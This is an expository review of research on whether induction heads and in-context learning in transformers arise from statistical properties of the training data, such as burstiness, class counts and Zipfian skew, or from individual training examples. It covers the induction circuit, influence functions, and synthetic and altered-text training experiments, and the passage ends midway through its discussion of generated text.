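# Whether learned mechanisms come from statistical properties of the training data or from individual training examples

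## The question, and the concepts needed to answer it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Its builders choose the architecture and the training text, but the procedures it uses to make predictions form in its numerical weights during training. Researchers have worked out only a few of these procedures. One of the best understood continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a passage and A appears again, the model predicts B. It does this even when an experimenter picks the tokens at random, so a stored table of common word pairs cannot explain it.

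Something in the training text led the network to learn this procedure. It could be an aggregate property of the text, such as how often pairs of words recur within a document, or it could be particular documents, such as a certain software licence or page of football results, without which the network would have learned the procedure later or not at all. Researchers need different methods to investigate the two explanations. Someone who wants to encourage or suppress a mechanism by choosing training data would adjust the mixture under the first explanation, and find and remove the relevant documents under the second.

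### The induction circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that contain components called attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to the positions up to that point and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current one. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic discovered that certain heads in two-layer transformers carry out the "A B ... A" completion, and named them induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for them in 34 transformers of many sizes.

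The circuit needs two heads in different layers. Given the tokens *blue lamp fell near blue*, the model should predict *lamp* next. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. Position 2 then encodes both its own token, *lamp*, and the token before it, *blue*. The induction head is in a later layer and acts at position 5. Its attention weights come from comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key, a vector computed at each earlier position. Here the query encodes *blue* and the keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is position 2, whose predecessor was *blue*. Position 1 contains *blue* but does not match, because no *blue* came before it. The induction head then copies the token at position 2 towards the output, which raises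 the probability of *lamp*.

One layer is normally not enough. A head computes the weight between two positions from what those positions contain, and before any other head has acted, position 2 contains only *lamp*, with no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by altering the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding token, which supplies what the previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models, which ordinarily gain little from a long context, then showed the improvement that otherwise requires two layers, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. Two layers with one head each are sufficient, and the experiments in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) use a transformer of that size whose layers contain only attention.

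Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which replicated the finding, described a more direct check in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group replaced a head's attention weights with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from deleting the head this reversed. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches (or to the first token if there was no match) reversed about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The account above is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but simplified for the induction head, which also does some looser matching between similar tokens.

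Large models contain too many interacting parts for anyone to verify the circuit weight by weight, so researchers identify induction heads by behaviour. The usual test feeds the model a random sequence of tokens $x$ twice in a row. The prefix-matching score of a head is the average attention that it pays, during the second copy, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

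$$\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \alpha\left(x_i,\; x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right)$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the random sequence, typically 50, and $\alpha$ is the attention from the token in its first argument to the token in its second. A token at position $i$ in the second copy occurred before at position $i-|x|$, and its successor stood one place further on, which gives the index in the formula. A perfect induction head would score 1. Random tokens keep ordinary word statistics from helping. The score covers only half of the definition in Olsson and colleagues, who also require that the head raise the output score of the token it attends to. In their models of more than 16 layers they found a few heads that match prefixes well and then push the matched token down.

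### When induction heads form

Induction heads appear early and abruptly. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for large models is perhaps the first 1 or 2%. The loss curve has a visible bump in the same window. They compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book before and after the bump. Afterwards the model was much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times. One paragraph is weak evidence, but copying from context would produce this mistake.

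Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier results that place the onset of induction heads anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion training tokens, and they fit a formula that accounts for much of this variation using only training settings. The number of tokens at onset is about $T B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$, where $B$ is the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes before each adjustment of its weights), $C$ is the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence) and $T = e^{13.26}$, about 574,000. Predicted and observed onsets correlate at 0.986, and the number of weights in the model did not affect the onset. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives an onset of about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and about 410 million for a batch of 512. Because the onset can differ ninefold on identical text, an experimenter who alters the data to see whether the onset moves has to keep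 both settings fixed.

### In-context learning and in-weights learning

Induction heads form at the same time as a model's in-context learning improves sharply. In-context learning is the use of information in the current input to make better predictions, without any change to the weights. In-weights learning instead relies on associations that training has stored in the weights. For example, a model uses in-weights learning to name the capital of France with no hint in the prompt, and in-context learning to use the name of a character who entered the story two paragraphs ago.

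One of the two common measures of in-context learning is how much lower the loss is late in a context than early in it. Olsson and colleagues subtract the average loss on the 500th token from the average loss on the 50th, so the difference is larger when the model gains more from the text in between. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) before the window in which induction heads form, and about 0.4 afterwards. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. This measure does not require choosing a task. However, because it is a difference, it can stay constant while the model improves at both positions, so a constant 0.4 does not prove that the model has stopped changing internally.

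The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model solves a new example of a task after seeing a few solved ones in the prompt. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) measures this with images of handwritten characters. The model sees four examples each of two characters that never occurred in training, with the labels 0 and 1 reassigned for every test sequence, and then has to label another image of one of them. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model can't get the answer from its weights, and guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. The test for in-weights learning instead asks for the usual label of a character familiar from training. That character does not occur in the context, so the model can only use its weights, and chance is usually 1 in 1,600.

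The evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning is strongest for small models and for the loss measure. When Olsson and colleagues deleted these heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning measured by loss disappeared. They ran no deletions on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. They concede that some other change, such as the network first learning to make layers cooperate, could have produced both. The link to few-shot accuracy is weaker still, since Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt that attributes few-shot performance to different heads, called function vector heads. A data property that produces induction heads may therefore fail to produce few-shot learning, and experiments that measure one should not count as evidence about the other without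 an argument connecting them.

### Properties of the data

Two statistical properties come up throughout the literature. An item is bursty if it tends to occur several times in one context and rarely elsewhere. Most English text never mentions the Dursleys, but a page that mentions them once is likely to do so again. In a Zipfian distribution, an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank: the item of rank $r$ occurs in proportion to $1/r^{a}$. When the exponent $a$ is 1, the hundredth most common word occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one, and many words hardly ever occur. Chan and colleagues observe that many natural languages have an exponent close to 1. In their experiments, in-context learning emerged when the data were bursty and contained many rare classes.

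Such properties should matter because a model has few chances to store information in its weights about a word that is rare overall, while the word's clustering makes the recent context a good guide to what comes next. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point in another comment on the work of Olsson and colleagues, who had speculated about the shortest context in which induction heads could form. He had found induction easy to learn on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens, and suspected that the limit depended on how useful induction is for predicting a given dataset rather than on the model.

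Within-sequence properties can be measured from one training sequence, such as how often a token pair repeats in it or how many times the item to be predicted has already appeared in the context. Cross-sequence properties exist only over many sequences, such as the number of different classes in the training set or the skew of their frequencies. Burstiness combines both kinds, since one sequence is enough to show that a word clusters there, but its rarity elsewhere depends on all the others. Deleting a sequence removes every repetition inside it but leaves a Zipf exponent almost unchanged.

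### Scoring individual examples

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour or to one of its parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, devotes a chapter to these methods.

The most literal measure of a training example's influence is the leave-one-out effect, the change in a measured quantity when the model is retrained without that example. Measuring it for every example requires a separate training run for each. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, add that for networks with several layers, determining the exact effect of even one example can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known. They also stress that the effect depends on the architecture,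 the training algorithm, the rest of the dataset and even the random seed. An example's measured influence therefore applies to one particular training set-up and may differ in another run.

An influence function replaces retraining with calculus. Suppose that training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Give one example, $z_i$, a small additional weight $\varepsilon$, and the minimum moves slightly, to $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$. The influence of $z_i$ on a measured quantity $f$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\varepsilon$ departs from zero:

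$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i) \;=\; \left.\frac{d f(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} \;=\; -\,\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

From right to left, $L(z_i;\hat\theta)$ is the loss on the example, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. Counting the example more heavily in the training loss pushes the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all $n$ examples. Its inverse turns the push into a displacement of the weights, which is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The gradient of $f$ (transposed, as $\top$ indicates) then converts that displacement into a change in $f$, the quantity of interest. Deleting the example means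 setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts a leave-one-out effect of $-\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)/n$.

The researcher chooses the quantity $f$. It is often the loss on one test input, but it can also be the prefix-matching score of one head, in which case a positive influence means that giving the example more weight would strengthen that head. The influence is a linear extrapolation from a very small change in that weight. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that $H$ is invertible. Large networks do not strictly meet these conditions, so practical methods rely on further approximations.

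Researchers usually score a group of examples by adding up the scores of its members. This is called additive attribution. They use the sum as an estimate of the group effect, which is the change in the measured quantity when they retrain the model without the whole group. The interaction is the difference between the group effect and the sum of the members' individual effects, and it need not be small.

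### Two tests

The distribution and the individual examples are two descriptions of the same dataset. Changing how often text repeats in a corpus means adding, removing or editing text, and removing any text changes some statistic, if only slightly, so asking which of the two "really" produced an induction head is pointless. The dispute is over which one can be used to predict what happens when someone changes the data.

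Suppose an attribution method ranks the documents in a corpus by their influence on an induction head, and the top-ranked documents are all highly repetitive licences, tables and song lyrics. Removing them and retraining the model weakens the head. Both sides would expect this result, because the removal takes out influential examples and also lowers the corpus's repetition rate.

A fixed-statistic test separates the two descriptions by replacing the examples while holding the statistic constant. The experimenter replaces the high-ranking documents with others, or with synthetic text, that have the same rate of repeated token pairs. If the head forms at the same point and to the same strength, the original documents were interchangeable with any others that repeat as much. Their scores may have been accurate for that run, but the repetition rate would have been enough to predict the outcome.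 If the head forms late or is weak, the repetition rate is not the whole explanation. The missing factor may be the particular content, or a second statistic that the replacement changed unnoticed, such as how reliably B follows A when A returns. This result is therefore evidence against the tested statistic, but only provisional evidence for the examples.

In a fixed-content test, the experimenter changes the statistic and keeps the content as similar as possible. One could cut the same documents into pieces and repack them so that passages which repeat each other's phrases end up in different contexts. Every word would still occur as often as before, but there would be less repetition within each context. For a cross-sequence property, one could draw on the same pool of sequences at different rates to make the class frequencies more or less uneven. If the head changes, the statistic has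 an effect that one could not have predicted from a list of influential documents, since the list is the same in both runs. If the head forms as before, the statistic merely accompanied the actual cause. Content never stays perfectly fixed. Repacking also breaks up stories and arguments, so the repacked text should be compared with text that is cut just as finely but keeps its repetitions together.

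Either test requires training new models, and a shift in the onset has to exceed the random variation between runs. This seems manageable for the timing of induction heads. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch and context size, using three random seeds for each, the onset varied little between seeds.

Both descriptions can also be made so broad that no test could refute them. A statistic with enough detail is a complete inventory of the corpus, so it predicts everything. The list of responsible examples can likewise grow to cover half the training set, and then it no longer identifies anything in particular. The claim that a statistic is responsible is therefore meaningful only if the statistic is short and someone specifies it before the experiment. The claim that individual examples are responsible is meaningful only if the set is small and other examples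 of the same kind would not have done as well.

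## Controlled experiments on synthetic sequences

In ordinary text, statistical properties occur together. A software manual repeats its terms, contains many rare words and keeps to one subject, so if manuals promoted in-context learning, it would be hard to tell which of these features was responsible. Synthetic data avoid this problem because the experimenter can change one setting of the random procedure that generates the sequences, train a new model and compare the results. The individual sequences differ between runs anyway, so a difference that recurs under every random seed comes from the setting and not from particular examples.

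### Labelling handwritten characters

Most of this work follows a design by Chan and colleagues. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. A training sequence consists of eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model has to predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise the labels as well as read them from the context. Earlier researchers on few-shot learning had reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so a network could only read them from the context.

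In a bursty sequence, the query's character occurs three times among the eight context images. A second character also occurs three times, so the model can't succeed by choosing the most frequent label. The model can solve such a sequence either by finding the matching images in the context and copying their label or by recalling the label from its weights. A non-bursty sequence consists entirely of randomly chosen images. With 1,600 characters, the query's character appears in the context in only about one in 200 of these sequences, so the model usually has to rely on its weights.

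Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 weights for 500,000 steps, with three or five runs per condition. Both strategies give the right answer on bursty training sequences, so separate tests are needed to tell which one a given dataset leads the model to adopt. These are the two tests from the previous section (arbitrary labels 0 and 1 for new characters, and the usual labels for familiar ones).

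The data alone are not sufficient. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one element at a time, never scored above chance on the in-context test after training on the same kind of data.

### Burstiness

Chan and colleagues first varied the proportion of bursty sequences in the training data. A higher proportion produced more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. This kind of burstiness is visible in a single sequence. The proportion is a property of the dataset, but each bursty sequence raises it slightly, so a method that scores individual examples could in principle detect the effect.

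However, changing the proportion of bursty sequences changes both how tightly the characters cluster and how often the context contains the answer. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, also point out that the non-bursty training sequences have the same form as the test of in-weights learning. A model trained only on bursty sequences has never seen this format, so part of the difference in in-weights scores may come from familiarity with it.

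Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, separated some of these factors in a simpler task. Random vectors replace the images. Each class $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, and an item from that class is

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets how much items of the same class differ. The context again holds eight item-label pairs, and there are 32 labels in total, which the classes share. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier. Two settings control burstiness: $B$, the number of times a class occurs in a bursty context, and $p_B$, the fraction of training sequences that are bursty.

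With $p_B = 1$ and $B$ at least 1, the context always contains the answer, and $B$ sets how many times it occurs. Reddy found that raising $B$ strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning, so repetition within the context seems to matter as well as the answer's presence. However, because the context has only eight places, raising $B$ also reduces the number of classes it holds, from eight at $B = 1$ to two at $B = 4$, which leaves fewer wrong labels to choose from.

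Whenever the fraction of bursty sequences, $p_B$, was below 1, the network ended up with in-weights learning. Reddy expected this because copying from the context solves only the bursty sequences, while memorising solves them all. The result seems to conflict with the strong in-context learning that Chan and colleagues obtained with 90% bursty sequences, but they stopped training after a fixed number of steps and had noticed that in-context learning tended to decline during training.

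Reddy looked for induction heads inside a trained network, which Chan and colleagues had not done. The training data also included sequences with new classes and random labels, which speed up in-context learning. At first the network learned only to guess one of the labels in the context, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then its accuracy jumped to nearly perfect. At the same moment, the first layer's attention concentrated on the previous token and the query's attention in the second layer concentrated on the correct label, which is the pattern of the induction circuit. Reddy also built a stripped-down network that represents the induction head with two adjustable numbers, one for each attention layer, and it responded to all the data properties as the full network did. This is good evidence that, for this task, the data properties act by helping or hindering the formation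 of an induction head.

### The number and variety of classes

Chan and colleagues next held the share of bursty sequences at 90% and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. In-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined. With training length fixed, each character also appeared one-sixteenth as often, so the decline might only have reflected fewer chances to memorise each one. They therefore compared models after equal numbers of exposures per character, and the model with 1,600 characters was still much slower to memorise them. A large number of characters did not produce in-context learning without burstiness.

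To reach 12,800 classes, they rotated and flipped the images and counted each version as a new character. In-context learning improved again, but they acknowledge a flaw in this step. Some characters are symmetrical, such as an O, which looks the same upside down, so the same shape now occurs with several labels. In a separate experiment, they found that having several labels for the same shape is enough to promote in-context learning.

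In that experiment, each character had several possible labels, one of which was chosen at random for each sequence and kept throughout it. This was meant to mimic ambiguous words, which usually keep one meaning within a passage. More labels per character produced more in-context learning. A reader could not tell from one sequence that a character had other labels, because its label varied only between sequences.

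The number of classes also cannot be determined from any one sequence, because a fully bursty sequence contains four characters whether the dataset has 100 or 1,600. Deleting data to change this number is hard too. Reducing a fully bursty dataset from 1,600 characters to a particular 100 would leave only about 14 sequences in every million, since all four characters in a sequence would have to be among the 100.

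Reddy found another cross-sequence effect of this kind. Early in training, the network guesses a label from the context, which works only if the dataset has more labels than one context holds. Reddy removed this phase by making the two numbers equal, so that every context contained every label exactly once. Only two of six runs then learned the in-context solution, while the other four learned slowly and reached a worse one. A sequence with eight items and eight different labels could occur in either dataset, so the reliability of the result depended on whether there were further labels elsewhere in the data.

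Chan and colleagues also tested variation within a class, comparing characters with a single image each, single images with random noise added, and the full set of 20 images per character. To their surprise, in-context learning tended to increase with variation, even though variation makes the images harder to recognise. They attribute this to variation hampering memorising more than matching within the context. On the full set, the difficulty of recognising the characters limited both memorising and in-context learning.

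A single sequence can show part of this property. If the query's character appears three times in the context, each in different handwriting, the sequence shows some of the variation but not how many other versions the dataset contains. Singh and colleagues (2023) varied the number of classes while keeping the total number of images at 256,000, comparing 12,800 classes of 20 images with 1,600 classes of 160. The dataset with more classes produced stronger and longer-lasting in-context learning. Increasing the number of images per class from 20 to 160 reduced it, so variation helps only up to a point. However, each class was also eight times rarer in the dataset with more classes, which they suggest may explain the difference.

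### Skewed frequencies

In all the experiments so far, every class was equally common across the dataset, and each model developed in-context learning or in-weights learning, but not much of both. Language models have both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that uneven frequencies were the reason, since a model could memorise the common classes and use the context for the rare ones.

They drew the 12,800 classes from Zipfian distributions with different exponents, again with 90% bursty sequences. As the exponent rises, the most common classes take up much more of the data. At exponent 0, all classes are equally frequent, and any ten of them make up less than 0.1% of the draws. The ten most common make up about 29% at exponent 1 and about 94% at exponent 2. At exponent 3, the three most common make up 97%.

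At exponent 0, the models learned in context and memorised almost nothing. As the skew increased, they lost in-context learning and became better at naming the ten most common classes. At exponent 1, both abilities were strong in the same model. Natural languages also have an exponent close to 1, but Chan and colleagues call this match a coincidence and warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions. The models did not memorise the remaining classes at any exponent.

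Reddy's small network gave the same result, with both abilities present at exponent 1. Reddy explains this as a race between memorisation and in-context learning. The network memorises the common classes early because they occur often, but the rare classes still contribute enough to the loss for it to learn an in-context solution. Once it finds that solution, its loss is close to zero on every class and memorisation stops. At higher exponents, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss for the network to learn the in-context solution.

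This is a fixed-content test of a cross-sequence property, since the same pool of classes serves every condition and only the rates change.

Some of the decline in measured in-context learning at high exponents may come from the labels used in the test. The model has to attach the labels 0 and 1 to new characters, but in the Zipfian experiments of Chan and colleagues, these labels belong to the two most common classes in the training data. Those classes make up 15% of the data at exponent 1 and 76% at exponent 2, so the model learns a stronger association between them and their labels as the exponent rises. Singh and colleagues (2023) saw little change when they tested with other labels, such as 15 and 20, but those experiments did not use skewed data.

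The success at exponent 1 also depends partly on how the in-context test is scored, because the test counts only the model's preference between the two labels in the context. When Chan and colleagues allowed every label as an answer, the models with exponent 1 did noticeably worse because they often gave a label from outside the context. They could match images in context, but they did not reliably use that ability unless the scoring restricted them to the two relevant labels.

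### In-context learning that fades

Singh and colleagues (2023) repeated the character experiment with bursty sequences only and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as Chan and colleagues. In-context learning rose, peaked after the point where the earlier experiment had stopped, and then disappeared. The training loss kept falling throughout. In-weights learning slowly replaced in-context learning, although the model could have answered every training sequence correctly by copying from the context.

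This changes how to interpret the earlier results, because a data property can affect how high in-context learning rises, when it peaks or how long it lasts, and a measurement at one moment can't separate these effects. More classes raised the peak and slowed the decline. Increasing the images per class from 10 to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak considerably and slowed the decline, and at exponent 2 in-context learning never appeared. The model may therefore have both abilities only temporarily at exponent 1. In-context learning also faded when the researchers replaced the images with the vectors that represent words and word fragments in LLaMA, a family of language models, though the sequences kept the same artificial format.

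The outcome also depends on training settings unrelated to the data. A moderate penalty on large weights appeared to stop the fading completely during the experiment, but it left almost no in-weights learning.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the cause in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The network had two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and each sequence contained two image-label pairs and a query. The training data had 12,800 classes and were always bursty. In-context learning appeared and then faded in this network too.

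The mechanism that replaced it is what the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. The weights store which label belongs to which character, and the network picks out that label from those in the context. At the end of training, the network named a character correctly only 0.08% of the time when the correct label was absent from the context, so this was not ordinary in-weights learning. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label in the context 98.7% of the time. The mechanism fits the broad definition of in-context learning because it uses the current input, but it cannot learn a new pairing from that input.

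They then traced the change through the layers. While in-context learning dominates, the first layer contains previous-token heads and the second contains induction heads. Later, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead of the previous token. The second-layer heads hardly change, but they are now part of the new strategy. To confirm this, the researchers combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier in the same run. The combined network behaved almost exactly as the original had at each of those points, except during an initial period before the second layer had formed.

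The network made very slow progress when trained on data that only in-context learning could solve, with pairings that changed from sequence to sequence. It learned in-context learning much faster from data that also allowed memorisation. The shared second layer helps to explain this difference. When the network was given a second layer from one that had finished training on the bursty data, it quickly learned to solve the harder data as well. Selecting training sequences by how strictly they require in-context learning would therefore have slowed learning here.

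The order of the training data also matters. In one experiment, a network trained on sequences that only the context-constrained strategy could solve before switching to ordinary bursty data. In-context learning appeared for a while if the switch came early, but never if it came late. The effect of bursty data therefore depends on what the network has already learned, which a statistic averaged over the whole training set doesn't capture.

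They also made in-context learning last by using the same image of a character in the context and the query. In the usual bursty sequence, the two images are drawn by different people. In-context learning showed no sign of declining in a larger 12-layer model either. This match is visible in a single sequence, and the dataset kept the same number of classes and its 20 images per character. The result also clarifies the earlier finding on variation within a class. Chan and colleagues had simultaneously increased variation between sequences, which makes memorising harder, and variation within a sequence, which makes matching harder. The two appear to have opposite effects on in-context learning.

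Exact matches may also explain why Reddy saw no fading. Reddy suggested that larger networks slowly memorise a finite training set, but the network Singh and colleagues used in 2025 also has only two layers. In most of Reddy's experiments $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, which makes two items from the same class almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. That is close to the condition under which in-context learning lasted. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two set-ups differ in other ways.

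### How many tasks a model needs to see

The number of classes has a counterpart in regression, which has no classes. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to fit linear functions of eight variables. A task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. Each sequence contains 16 pairs $(x_j, y_j)$, where $x_j$ is a random vector and $y_j = w^\top x_j$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The model has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it.

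For training, the researchers fixed a pool of $M$ hidden vectors and chose one from it for every sequence, always with new values of $x$ and new noise. They could then ask whether the model solved only the tasks in the pool or also new ones. An advantage of this problem is that the best possible predictor is known exactly in both cases. If the task must come from the pool, the best estimate of $w$ is a weighted average of the pool's members,

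$$\hat w_{\text{pool}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error that the $i$-th vector makes on the pairs seen so far. Vectors that fit the context badly get almost no weight. If the task can be any vector from the normal distribution that produced the pool, the best estimate is ridge regression,

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

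where the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, $y$ lists their targets and $I$ is the identity matrix. This formula does not mention the pool. Both predictors use the context, but one uses it to recognise a stored task and the other to work out a task from scratch.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformers behaved like the pool predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. The change looked gradual until the researchers varied the amount of training at each pool size, from 128 million sequences to 512 million. For pools of about 1,000 to 16,384 tasks, more training made the models more specialised in those tasks, as one would expect, and moved their predictions away from ridge regression. From 32,768 tasks upwards, more training moved predictions towards ridge regression and made the models better at tasks outside the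 pool, even though the pool predictor would have given a lower training loss.

When the total number of sequences is fixed, a larger pool of tasks means fewer sequences for each task, just as more characters mean fewer exposures to each. Varying the amount of training separated these two factors by changing the number of sequences per task while the pool stayed the same. The direction of the effect depended on the size of the pool, so the rarity of each task can't explain the result alone.

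The threshold depends on both the data and the model. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for problems with 8 variables, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller model, and a penalty on large weights lowered it, though with worse predictions.

It is less certain that the threshold is permanent. For small pools, a model came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away, much as in-context learning faded in the character experiments. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal in the small model, even with four times the usual training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reproduced both the effect of the number of tasks and the fading in three problems, including this one. They found that the time before a model reverts to its stored tasks grows more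 than proportionally with the number of tasks. If that trend continues, a model above the threshold might also revert, but only after much longer training than any experiment has used.

Each sequence belongs to one task, so it looks the same whether the pool holds 16,000 tasks or 33,000. Deleting one sequence doesn't change which tasks are in the pool, and deleting all of a task's sequences removes only one task out of thousands. There is no reason to think that any particular task matters.

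### Interchangeable examples

Singh and colleagues estimated in 2023 that their version of the character task, with 1,600 characters, allows about $1.87 \times 10^{27}$ bursty sequences. The longest run had 50 million steps of 32 sequences each, so it used at most 1.6 billion of them. Two runs with independent random draws would almost certainly share no sequences. If both develop in-context learning on a similar schedule, no particular sequence was necessary for it.

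The character experiments use only 32,000 images, and the longest run trains the model on each one about 450,000 times. These experiments therefore don't rule out that some images or characters matter more than others. Reddy's task is stricter because each of the six runs in every condition uses newly drawn training data.

Singh and colleagues (2025) varied the data seed and the network's initial weights separately. Changing the seed that generates and orders the data made little or no difference to the rise and fall of in-context learning, but changing the initial weights shifted the timing. In the 2023 experiments on the LLaMA version of the task, in-context learning never emerged from one set of initial weights. Chance affected the outcomes of these experiments mainly through the initial weights, and much less through which examples the network saw.

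This is about as direct as a fixed-statistic test can be, and its results support the statistical explanation. But the design also favours that explanation. The generating procedure makes all bursty sequences alike except for their characters, so it would be surprising if any one of them were indispensable. Documents in a real corpus differ in kind. The character task has no equivalent of a long table with thousands of exact repetitions, so the experiments don't show whether a few hundred such documents would have a disproportionate effect.

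The tasks are also very small. Chan and colleagues used sequences of 17 elements and trained the model to predict only the last one, whereas a language model predicts every token and can use the context in many different ways. At this scale, even the choice of components can decide the result. In the two-layer network of 2025, in-context learning emerged with only one of three common ways of encoding position, a restriction that larger networks do not have. The experiments show that burstiness, many classes and moderate skew can be enough to produce in-context learning in a transformer, but they cannot show that these properties of real text produce it in a language model, where there are other sources of repetition and the proportions are different.

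## Experiments that alter the text a language model is trained on

Researchers have trained language models on altered text to find out which properties of the text matter. They have selected passages, generated text with chosen statistics, and corrupted particular tokens. In other experiments, they have left the text intact but ignored some of the model's errors during training. Training is expensive, so the models in these experiments are small by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion weights.

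### Selecting repetitive passages

Aoyama and colleagues first worked with real English web text, which they cut into passages as long as the model's context. They separated the passages that contain a repeated pair of adjacent tokens from those that don't. They mixed the two kinds in different proportions and trained a small transformer, with two layers of eight heads, on a billion tokens of each mixture. Because they kept the passages whole, the grammar stayed intact.

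Raising the proportion of passages that contained a repeated pair made the best head's prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher. At only 30%, no induction head formed. The proportion had no clear effect on when the rise began, but with so few models, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

Selecting passages by whether they contain repeated pairs does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the two groups probably also differ in subject and style. The selection also treats a passage with one repeated pair the same as a passage with twenty.

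### Frequency and reliability

For finer control, Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities, which they illustrate with a sequence of ten tokens:

$$A\;\;B\;\;C\;\;D\;\;E\;\;F\;\;A\;\;B\;\;E\;\;F$$

Frequency, written $P(A,B,\ldots,A)$, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. The last four of the ten tokens have, so the frequency is 4/10. Reliability, written $P(B \mid A,B,\ldots,A)$, is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by a token that followed them before. B follows A both times, and F follows E both times. The second B does not count, because E follows it instead of C. The last F has no successor but is still one of the four repeated tokens, so the reliability is 2/4. Multiplying the two gives 0.2, the number of repeated pairs per token.

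Frequency therefore measures how often a model could apply the induction rule, and reliability measures how often the rule would give the right answer.

The researchers then generated text with chosen values of frequency and reliability. They counted how often each token follows every other token in English web text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and sampled sequences of 64 tokens based on these counts. The first half of each sequence contained no repetition, and the second half had the chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

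Induction heads formed in many of the models trained on generated text, which imitates the word pairs of English but contains no real documents. A model can therefore develop induction heads without training on any particular licence, table or song lyric.

With $P_A$ for frequency and $P_B$ for reliability, the best head's prefix-matching score at the end of training was approximately

$$\sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln P_A + 1.251\ln P_B + 2.322)\big)$$

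where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The predicted score is 0.5 along the curve

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

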